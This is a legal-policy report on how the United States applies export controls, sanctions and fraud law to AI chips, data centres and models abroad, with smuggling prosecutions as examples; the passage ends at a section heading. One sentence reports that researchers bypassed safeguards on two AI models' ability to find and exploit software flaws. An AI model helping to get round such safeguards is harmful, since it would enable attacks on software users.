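# How the United States Enforces AI-Related Rules Against People and Companies Abroad

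## What long-arm jurisdiction means and which AI rules it enforces

Long-arm jurisdiction, in the broad sense, is a country's use of its own law against people or conduct outside its territory. The United States uses it to keep advanced AI chips out of China and to punish people abroad who steal American AI technology or lie to obtain it. Congress passed most of the statutes involved long before AI chips went on sale, and the court decisions that limit their reach concern other subjects, such as cigarettes and trademarks.

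A criminal case before the federal court in Manhattan is a good example. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, described a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. False papers named the company as the end user. According to the indictment, large numbers of the servers then went on to China in unmarked boxes, without the licence that US rules require. The charges are allegations. Prosecutors widened them on 8 December 2026, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao. He is a Chinese electronics executive who, as PBS News reported in *Chinese CEO working on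 behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), allegedly acted for a company called Megaspeed. (The December announcement speaks of "Super Intelligence" technology, the administration's official term for AI since late September 2026.)

A buyer of this kind is based abroad, takes delivery abroad and ships the goods from one foreign country to another. What gives a US court authority over that buyer?

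### Making law, trying a person, making an arrest

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make laws governing conduct, including conduct abroad. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is a court's power to apply those laws to a particular person. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to arrest, search or seize, which a country can normally use only within its own borders.

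A state can have one of these powers and lack another. The law professor William Dodge gives an example in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part I)* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2023). The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 lets people sue companies that deal in property confiscated by Cuba, and Congress clearly meant it to deter foreign firms from investing in Cuba. But courts in the United States have been unable to apply it to foreign companies, because those companies lack enough contact with the country for its courts to hear cases against them.

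Enforcement abroad depends on other governments. American investigators need another country's acquiescence or consent to work there, and preferably its help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2023). In the server case, agents arrested two of the three original defendants in March 2026. The third, a general manager in the manufacturer's Taiwan office, remained a fugitive, so nobody could bring him to court even though the indictment applied equally to him.

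The Congressional Research Service also found few recent cases on the foreign reach of American criminal law, and suggested that the obstacles may have become too great. The server case does not really refute that, because much of it happened in the United States, where the manufacturer has its business and workers assembled many of the servers.

### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

Under customary international law, a state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates, in the words of the American Law Institute's 2018 restatement of US foreign relations law, an influential summary by legal scholars and judges. Four kinds of connection matter for AI.

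Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. It extends to crimes committed only partly inside the country, so it covers a scheme to ship servers out of an American factory even if most of the later steps take place in Asia.

The nationality principle allows a state to regulate its own citizens wherever they live. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld a contempt conviction against an American in Paris who had ignored a federal subpoena. One of the server defendants is a US citizen, so US law could bind him anywhere.

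Foreign conduct can fall under US jurisdiction because of its effects when it does substantial harm inside the United States. American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C in 2005 for fixing export prices, and a US court awarded $147 million even though the sellers had made their agreement in China. In 2021 an appeals court ordered the case dismissed because Chinese law had required the price-fixing and China had the stronger interest in applying its own rules.

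Protection of the state covers a narrow class of acts by foreigners abroad that threaten its security or the working of its government, such as espionage and counterfeiting. US courts also require that states with reasonably developed legal systems generally recognise the conduct as a crime. Chip smuggling seems to meet the security requirement, since the Commerce Department justifies the licence rules on national security grounds, but breaking another country's licence rule meets the second requirement less clearly than spying does. Prosecutors have a stronger case for jurisdiction when they can also show a territorial link.

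(States also claim jurisdiction over crimes against their nationals and over universally condemned crimes such as piracy. Neither has much to do with AI enforcement so far.)

China's own Criminal Law relies on all of these bases, as Dodge points out on the Transnational Litigation Blog. The two governments therefore disagree less about the bases themselves than about how weak a connection can be and still support jurisdiction.

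American judges try to read a statute so that it does not conflict with international law, but they apply the statute if Congress has clearly gone further. The Constitution is a somewhat firmer limit. Some federal appeals courts hold that due process requires a link, or nexus, between the defendant and the United States, while the appeals court in Washington, D.C., has repeatedly declined to decide the point. Due process also requires fair notice, so a foreigner whose conduct was lawful at home might persuade a judge that he could not have known about an American prohibition. That defence is weak for anyone whose conduct was what courts call "self-evidently criminal". The server defendants, for example, allegedly set up thousands of dummy machines to fool inspectors.

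### The presumption against extraterritoriality

Congress has broad power to regulate conduct abroad, so most court disputes are about whether it used that power. US courts start from the presumption against extraterritoriality, the rule that a statute covers only domestic conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The Supreme Court justifies the rule on the grounds that applying American law in other countries can cause international discord and that Congress usually has domestic problems in mind when it legislates.

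Courts apply the presumption in two steps, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2016) laid out in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community*:

1. Has Congress clearly indicated that the provision applies abroad? If so, it applies as far as Congress provided, and the inquiry ends.
2. If not, what is the provision's "focus", and did the conduct relevant to that focus occur in the United States? If it did, the case is domestic and may proceed, even if other conduct took place abroad. If it did not, the case fails, whatever else happened on American soil.

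At the first step, an explicit statement in the law that it covers foreign conduct helps but is not essential. RICO, the federal racketeering law at issue in *RJR Nabisco*, has no such statement. But it builds on a list of other crimes, some of which expressly cover acts abroad, and all seven justices who took part found this a clear enough indication that RICO's criminal provisions can apply abroad too.

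The second step comes from *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), a securities fraud case. The alleged deception took place in Florida, but the affected share transactions were in Australia. The Court decided that the securities law focuses on the transaction rather than the deception, so the suit failed.

The Court tightened this step in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023). Hetronic, an Oklahoma maker of remote controls for construction machinery, sued its former distributors in Austria and Germany for selling their own products under its brand. A jury awarded it about $96 million for their worldwide sales, only 3% of which were destined for the United States. All nine justices agreed that the award could not stand but split five to four over why, as Dodge explains in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies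 Only to Domestic Conduct* (2023). Four justices thought trademark law should apply whenever its focus, consumer confusion, occurs in the United States. The majority held that the infringing use of the trademark must itself be domestic, even if it confuses American consumers.

Under the majority's rule, harm to the United States is not enough to support an AI prosecution under a statute that does not mention foreign conduct. If a foreign company's actions abroad weaken American security or cause an American laboratory to lose its lead, prosecutors must find relevant conduct inside the country unless Congress has clearly covered those actions. Dodge, who filed a brief on the losing side, thinks the rule will sometimes defeat what Congress wanted, but in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) he still calls *RJR Nabisco* the leading decision on the presumption. The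 Supreme Court continues to use the presumption. In June it held in *Mullin v. Al Otro Lado* (2026) that a person stopped on the Mexican side of the border has not arrived in the United States for purposes of asylum law, and the majority added that the presumption would have settled any remaining doubt.

How much the second step limits prosecutors depends on what a judge decides the statute's focus is. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon*, in the *Virginia Law Review*, relays the law professor Lea Brilmayer's complaint that Congress must be emphatic at step one while judges decide for themselves at step two which domestic contacts count. The wire fraud statute, for example, punishes schemes to defraud that use electronic communications. Appeals courts disagree about whether it applies abroad, but they seldom need to settle the matter, because if the focus is the use of American wires, a scheme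 run from another continent counts as domestic once a message passes through the United States.

*Neither Here nor There*, Petty's 2022 comment in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, shows how this reasoning can lead to a troubling result. An email from Japan to England may cross the United States by cable without the sender's knowledge. Petty imagines a swindler in Japan who tries to avoid American law by emailing only people he has confirmed live in Japan and taking their money in cash. By Petty's account, a growing number of US courts would find even him liable. The case for liability is much stronger against a chip buyer who emails a false end-user statement to an American manufacturer.

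### Two meanings of "long-arm"

In American civil procedure, "long-arm jurisdiction" refers narrowly to a court's power over a defendant based outside the state where the court sits. The modern rule goes back to *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), in which the Supreme Court allowed a state's courts to hear a case against an absent defendant that had certain "minimum contacts" with the state.

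Chinese officials use "long-arm jurisdiction" for nearly every use of American law against foreigners. In *The U.S. Willful Practice of Long-arm Jurisdiction and its Perils* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs applies the term to sanctions, the Commerce Department's lists of restricted companies, demands for evidence held abroad and criminal prosecutions. The Ministry defines it as "an arbitrary judicial practice" that rests on American power and financial dominance. A week later, at *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2023* (2023), the spokesperson repeated this definition when asked whether controls on chip exports counted.

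The Ministry also claims that Washington uses "minimum contacts" to stretch its law, so that clearing a payment in dollars or using the US mail is enough. Dodge objects that the doctrine restricts US courts, which can try a foreign defendant only if minimum contacts exist, and the failure of the Helms-Burton suits shows that courts enforce this condition. He is right about the doctrine, but the Ministry's description of the practical levers is harder to dismiss. It says that Washington exploits foreign companies' reliance on dollar business, the American market and American technology, and US agencies do build their cases on two of these, the dollar and the technology. Other states object to much more than the term "long-arm jurisdiction", but its broad sense is useful even to someone who rejects the accusation that comes with it.

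### The AI-related rules that reach abroad

Four bodies of law do most of the work.

| Body of law | What it forbids in AI cases | Usual link to the United States | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls (Export Control Reform Act) | Sending controlled chips or servers to China without a Commerce Department licence, including from a third country | The chip or server itself | 20 years |
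| Trade secret law (Economic Espionage Act) | Stealing chip designs, source code or other secret technology | An American offender, or an act in the United States that furthers the theft | 10 years, or 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government |
| Sanctions (International Emergency Economic Powers Act) | Prohibited dealings with people, companies or countries under US sanctions | An American party, or a payment through a US bank | 20 years |
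| Fraud (wire fraud statute) | Lying to obtain money or property, such as restricted servers | An email, call or payment over US wires | 20 years |

The two-step test gives different results for these statutes. The Export Control Reform Act explicitly applies abroad, covering reexports (shipments of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another) by foreigners as well as Americans. The Economic Espionage Act also explicitly covers conduct abroad, as long as the case has one of the links in the table. Sanctions law applies to people and property under US jurisdiction, so much depends on whether a payment went through an American bank. For the reasons above, a wire fraud case usually has to qualify as domestic.

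Prosecutors often combine charges. The original server defendants each face one count of conspiring to violate the export control statute. They also face counts of conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, each of which carries up to five years in prison.

All four bodies of law protect national security, foreign policy or someone's property, and none regulates how safely a developer builds or tests an AI model. As of early December 2026, the United States had no binding federal safety rule for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and Congress had not enacted any of the proposals before it. A foreign laboratory that lawfully buys a server and uses it to train a dangerous model therefore breaks no federal safety rule, though a foreign broker who lies about where the same server is going can face 20 years in an American prison.

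## Export controls that follow a chip around the world

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over goods, software and technology. Once an item comes under the department's Export Administration Regulations, those rules bind anyone who later owns or holds it, of any nationality, in any country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the regulations, decides on licences and fines companies that break the rules.

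### How an item comes under the regulations

American origin is the simplest basis for U.S. jurisdiction. BIS claims authority over everything in the United States and everything made there, even after it leaves the country. Taiwanese factories have made most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but a server assembled in California with those chips is an American product and remains one after it is shipped to Malaysia.

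Goods made abroad are also subject to US export controls if they contain enough American content. The usual minimum is 25% of the product's value, counting only content that would itself need a licence for the destination. For a few heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran, the minimum is 10%. Accelerators, the chips that do the bulk arithmetic in AI, account for most of the price of an AI server, so a server built in Penang with American accelerators easily passes 25%.

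The foreign direct product rule can cover goods that contain no American parts. An item needs a licence for the buyers and destinations that BIS has named if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software. The law firm Morvillo Abramowitz (2026) gives the example of a component produced entirely in Germany on equipment that incorporates American software.

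The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, when it was aimed at the Soviet bloc, and officials rarely used it for the next six decades. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote it to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from chips made by foreign foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs). Versions aimed at Russia and at China's AI and supercomputing industries followed in 2022. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the rule to chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so very few AI chips fall outside the rule. Of the US rules in this field, it has the weakest "genuine connection" to the United States, the link that international law calls for, because the seller, buyer, factory and goods can all be foreign.

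Whether an item covered by the regulations needs a licence depends on its technical classification, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Advanced AI chips (classified as 3A090) and the servers that contain them (4A090) need a licence to be sent to China.

The Entity List adds restrictions on named parties. BIS lists a foreign company or institution when officials have specific grounds to believe it acts against American security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers anywhere in the world then generally need a licence to send it any item covered by the regulations, even an ordinary hard drive. For some parties, BIS attaches a footnote that also applies the foreign direct product rule. In October 2023 it did this to two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries making chips for these companies then needed an American licence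 to deliver them, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had last added a name to the list in October 2025. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the agency had not gone so long without an addition since 2008. At the same time, the agency was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

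### A server in Kuala Lumpur

Suppose a dealer in Kuala Lumpur bought an eight-chip Nvidia server from a Californian manufacturer in 2025. Selling to a Malaysian company for use in Malaysia needed no licence at the time. A year later, the dealer sells the server to a buyer in Shenzhen. Both companies are Asian, Malaysian law governs their contract, and the buyer pays in ringgit.

The regulations still cover the server because it is an American product, and its chips put it in a class that needs a licence for China. The dealer's sale to Shenzhen is a reexport, which the Act treats much like a shipment from California. The dealer therefore needs the same licence the manufacturer would have needed, no matter how many owners the server has had in between.

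The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse licenses for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review, so a dealer who applies for a license might get one.

Suppose the dealer sells to the Shenzhen company's Malaysian subsidiary instead, and the server never leaves Kuala Lumpur. The regulations call a change of user or use within one foreign country an "in-country transfer", which can also need a licence. Since November 2023 BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going to any company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or "Country Group D:5", the American list of more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

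That requirement became unclear in 2025. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that BIS had moved it to a different part of the regulations through the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that scheme. Some Chinese AI companies with operations in places like Malaysia may have used the opening to buy high-end Nvidia chips through subsidiaries, according to Quartz (2026). Around the end of May 2026, BIS responded with guidance that the requirement had applied since 2023 and had never lapsed. The text of the regulations may support that position, but a company that read the 2025 announcement in good faith has a decent argument that it lacked fair notice, at least against a criminal charge.

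### What a seller has to know

Civil liability usually does not depend on state of mind, so BIS can fine a company that ships a controlled chip to China by mistake. The maximum fine per violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also ban a company from receiving American exports, which may be far worse for a technology firm than the fine.

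"Knowledge" matters when the need for a licence depends on what the buyer will do with the item. Under the regulations, it includes awareness that something is highly probable, which BIS may infer from a person's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of the facts. A reseller who deliberately avoids asking where 500 servers are going can therefore have "knowledge" of their destination.

The regulations also forbid anyone from selling, storing, financing or servicing an item knowing that someone has broken the rules in connection with it. Taken literally, this would require a data centre to stop using chips if it learns that a supplier obtained them improperly. The 2026 guidance allows bona fide operators whose business is otherwise lawful to keep using and servicing such chips until further notice, but BIS did not define "bona fide operators" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

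Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted "willfully". In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court read that word to mean knowing that the conduct is unlawful, without necessarily knowing which law forbids it. Courts have generally taken the same approach to export crimes. False end-user papers and dummy servers are useful evidence of willfulness because people seldom go to such trouble over something they think is legal.

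### What companies have paid

Three settlements show how the civil and criminal standards work on foreign sales. None concerned AI chips, but the legal theories carry over directly.

In April 2023 Seagate, the American disk drive maker, agreed to pay BIS $300 million in a purely civil case for selling Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, after the 2020 change to the foreign direct product rule. Its two main competitors had stopped supplying Huawei. BIS alleged that Seagate had checked for American technology only in the last stage of its manufacturing process, when the rule required it to check the whole process.

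Cadence, a California company that makes chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy and paid more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Its customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had sold to the university under another name, which made the case criminal. The government did not need a foreign direct product rule because the design tools were American.

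In June 2026 the German engineering group Bosch settled with US authorities over about $72.4 million worth of foreign-made sensors and automotive software that two of its German subsidiaries had exported to Huawei and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024. Bosch's compliance staff thought the foreign direct product rule applied only to physical goods, and the company failed to act when other firms warned it. Bosch reported itself and said its mistakes were unintentional. The Justice Department declined to prosecute but made the company give up $11.4 million, and BIS imposed a civil penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the sales.

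Morvillo Abramowitz saw the outcome as both a success story and a warning. The warning probably matters more to a foreign company, since a sincere misreading of a very complicated rule still cost Bosch almost $48 million. Bosch settled, as Seagate did, so no court had to decide how far the foreign direct product rule may reach.

### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could avoid much of this by renting chips over the internet, sending in data and getting results back while the chips stayed where they were. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity this way, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American export controls did not bar data centres from serving customers in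 countries to which shipping the chips would have required a licence.

BIS had narrowed this freedom slightly. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* summarises its May 2025 policy, which covered chip exporters who know that a foreign cloud provider will use the chips to train AI models for Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS was concerned that such models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* suggested that by putting providers on notice, BIS may have made it easier to attribute "knowledge" to them later.

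In January 2026 the House passed a broader remedy, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access as it does exports. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) noted that cloud companies had built their compliance systems on the understanding that computing power was not an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) described the bill as a response to what many saw as a gap in BIS's powers.

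The administration acted without waiting for the bill to become law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public comments on it. Commerce relied on the 2018 Act to skip advance notice, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The Act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public first and lets courts strike down arbitrary rules.

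The drafting was unusual too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Council on Foreign Relations fellow said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

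The rule regulates physical chips and what data centres may do with them, not remote access itself. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The data centre can be anywhere abroad, and officials will consider applications case by case. Chips that never leave the United States appear to fall outside the rule because nobody exports them, so a Chinese company could in principle still rent the same chips in a Virginia data centre.

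Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a detailed account of how the rule works in practice:

- **Changes of use.** A Malaysian operator may buy chips for local customers and start serving a large Chinese one two years later. That change is itself a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export.
- **Linked data centres.** Operators must add together facilities that they have networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, so splitting a cluster between two buildings does not help.
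- **No minimum content.** American chips remain covered after a foreign manufacturer builds them into its own product, however small their share of the value.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies run, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption may be hard to enforce because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and an operator who relies on it has to know which the customer is using them for.

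Data centres that supplied significant computing power to such companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that do not "face future export restrictions".

The treatment of older arrangements is the most disputed part of the rule. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of past data centre deployments significant but contestable. If serving Chinese customers was already unlawful, BIS could fine operators heavily for doing so before November.

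Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions. They can also point out that BIS itself calls the licence requirement a "new control" and gave existing services time to apply, which would be odd if the conduct had been illegal all along. BIS can reply that since 2023 it has required a licence for chips supplied *for* a Chinese-headquartered company as well as *to* one, and that it warned the industry about training in its 2025 policy. That reply seems strong against an operator who bought a hall full of servers for a single Chinese tenant, but weak against a general cloud provider with some Chinese customers among many.

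### How many chips make a "significant" amount

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". BIS adopted this measure when it tightened its original 2022 chip controls in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The regulations calculate a chip's score like this:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. The formula includes the 2 because engineers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with, so a chip scores higher with 16-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones at the same speed.

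Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator introduced in 2022, has an advertised speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes that the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. The regulations do not allow for this, so the relevant speed is about 989.5 trillion, or 494.75 MacTOPS:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre crosses the threshold with 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. Newer chips have higher scores, so fewer are needed. Nvidia's B200 scores roughly 36,000, and about 334 are enough.

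This is not much hardware by the standards of AI development. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same score. That cluster totals about 32 million units, or 2.7 times the threshold.

But the score measures computing speed, not how long a customer uses the chips. A customer who rents 700 H100s stays below the threshold, and over a year those chips would supply about 6.1 million chip-hours. DeepSeek put the final training run of V3 at about 2.8 million. So a patient Chinese developer could apparently still train a model of that size without anyone needing a licence, although the largest current models take far more computing than V3 did. Renting from several unconnected operators would let the developer use even more chips without a licence. Morrison Foerster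 says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up capacity before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

### Five countries and a warning to others

BIS also added a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It considers the risk of diversion, meaning delivery to a destination or user other than the declared one, higher than normal in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

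This changes the position of the dealer in Kuala Lumpur. Under the old arrangement BIS had no say over the first sale and depended on the dealer to apply before reselling to China. Now officials can look into the buyer before the server leaves California. (Megaspeed, the company in the December indictment, is based in Singapore.)

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia can bring in chips without a licence but still needs one to give Chinese customers more than 12,000,000 units of processing performance. Malaysian competitors need a licence either way, so the exemption gives American firms a commercial advantage, whatever the security reasons for it.

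The rule also requires a foundry that makes an advanced chip for an outside designer to presume that the chip is a controlled data centre chip unless the foundry can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to show this for designers in countries that face a licence requirement.

Commerce also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower standing in the American export control system, and Entity List designations for the people and companies involved. Import restrictions and a lower standing would affect a country's exporters and technology firms in general, even those that have never handled a smuggled chip. Commerce evidently wants other governments to do some of the policing, since American agents cannot inspect a warehouse in Johor on their own authority.

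### Can an AI model be an export?

The November rule also removed the only classification that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written for AI models. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created that classification, 4E091, in January 2025 to control the weights of certain advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The control applied only to closed weights, which developers do not publish. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the whole framework, and has now done so.

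Yet in June 2026 the same department used export controls to take two of the world's most capable models off the market. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. This covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationalities, so it switched the models off for everyone.

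Letters like this are legally called "is-informed" letters because they inform a company that a particular transaction needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to chip and equipment makers about specific Chinese customers. The letters are private and take effect without a published rule. No earlier letter was as broad as this one, which covered every foreigner in the world.

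The letter rested on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The letter had some factual support, because researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards on the models' ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic, however, described the weaknesses as minor and common to other models.

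The legal objections are more serious. The regulations cover "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 say that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or technology, and Mayer Brown read the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to control remote access. The letter also applied to Canadians, although Canada is not one of the countries named in the military intelligence provision.

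These objections are much weaker against the November data centre rule, which controls physical chips. The rule's legal basis, unlike the June letter's, does not depend on treating remote use as an export.

Commerce soon withdrew the controls. On 26 June it dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations and for foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its letter making the change. Commerce then lifted the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found it unclear what new assurances had changed officials' minds.

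Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the episode before a House committee in July. He said the agency did not need agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, because it was issuing a letter and not deciding on a licence. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

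Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Anthropic's Fable 5. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. Commerce has since withdrawn the restriction, so a judge may well find that there is nothing left to decide. A later challenger would probably have to show that Commerce had no power to send such a letter, because the Act's exemption from ordinary administrative review makes it hard to argue that the letter was merely unreasonable.

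## Prosecutions for smuggling AI chips

The export rules apply equally to a dealer in Malaysia and one in California, but a criminal trial requires the defendant to be present and prosecutors to prove that he knew he was breaking the law. Since 2025 the Justice Department has brought a series of cases over Nvidia chips bound for China. Four of them, in Manhattan, Houston, Tampa and Atlanta, have 14 defendants in total. Twelve surrendered or were arrested in the United States, and two are fugitives. Two of the 14 have pleaded guilty, and the charges against the rest are allegations.

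### The server case in Manhattan

The lead defendant in *United States v. Liaw*, the $2.5 billion server case, is Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a 71-year-old US citizen. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the original indictment, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes him as a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company that made the servers. Prosecutors do not name the company, but it is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The company is not charged in the case.

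Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the manufacturer's Taiwan office, told executives of a Southeast Asian company what to order. The manufacturer shipped the servers to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to the buyer in Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them for China. Between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers allegedly reached China this way, about a fifth of everything the buyer bought over two years.

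The defendants had to get past the manufacturer's compliance team. When the team audited the buyer in August 2025, it allegedly found a rented warehouse full of dummies, nonworking physical copies of the servers. The real servers were already gone. Some of the same dummies were later set out for Commerce Department inspectors. Surveillance cameras filmed Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker from Taiwan whom prosecutors call a "fixer", preparing them with another broker. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and move them onto the dummies and their boxes. Prosecutors also have encrypted messages about quantities and delivery locations in China.

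All three original counts charge conspiracy. One is conspiracy to defraud the United States, which covers agreements to obstruct a government agency by deceit even if the government loses no money. The staged inspection fits that charge well.

The smuggling count applies only if the goods left the United States illegally. That fits this case, because false papers allegedly covered the servers from the time they were ordered. It would fit the Kuala Lumpur dealer much less well, because he bought his server lawfully and decided a year later to sell it to China. Prosecutors would probably have to charge him under the export control statute alone.

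Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to the three conspiracies and to a fourth, to obstruct justice, that was not in the March indictment. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. Sun's plea is not evidence against Liaw, and judges tell jurors so, but it could still hurt Liaw badly if Sun testifies.

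The December indictment drops Sun, who no longer needs a trial, and adds Shao. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed, helped coordinate their shipment to China, and used companies he controlled to hide who the orders were for. Scribner (2026) reported in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that some of the chips allegedly went to a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Shao faces the same three conspiracy counts as Liaw and Chang, with a combined maximum sentence of 30 years. He and Chang are fugitives.

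### Megaspeed

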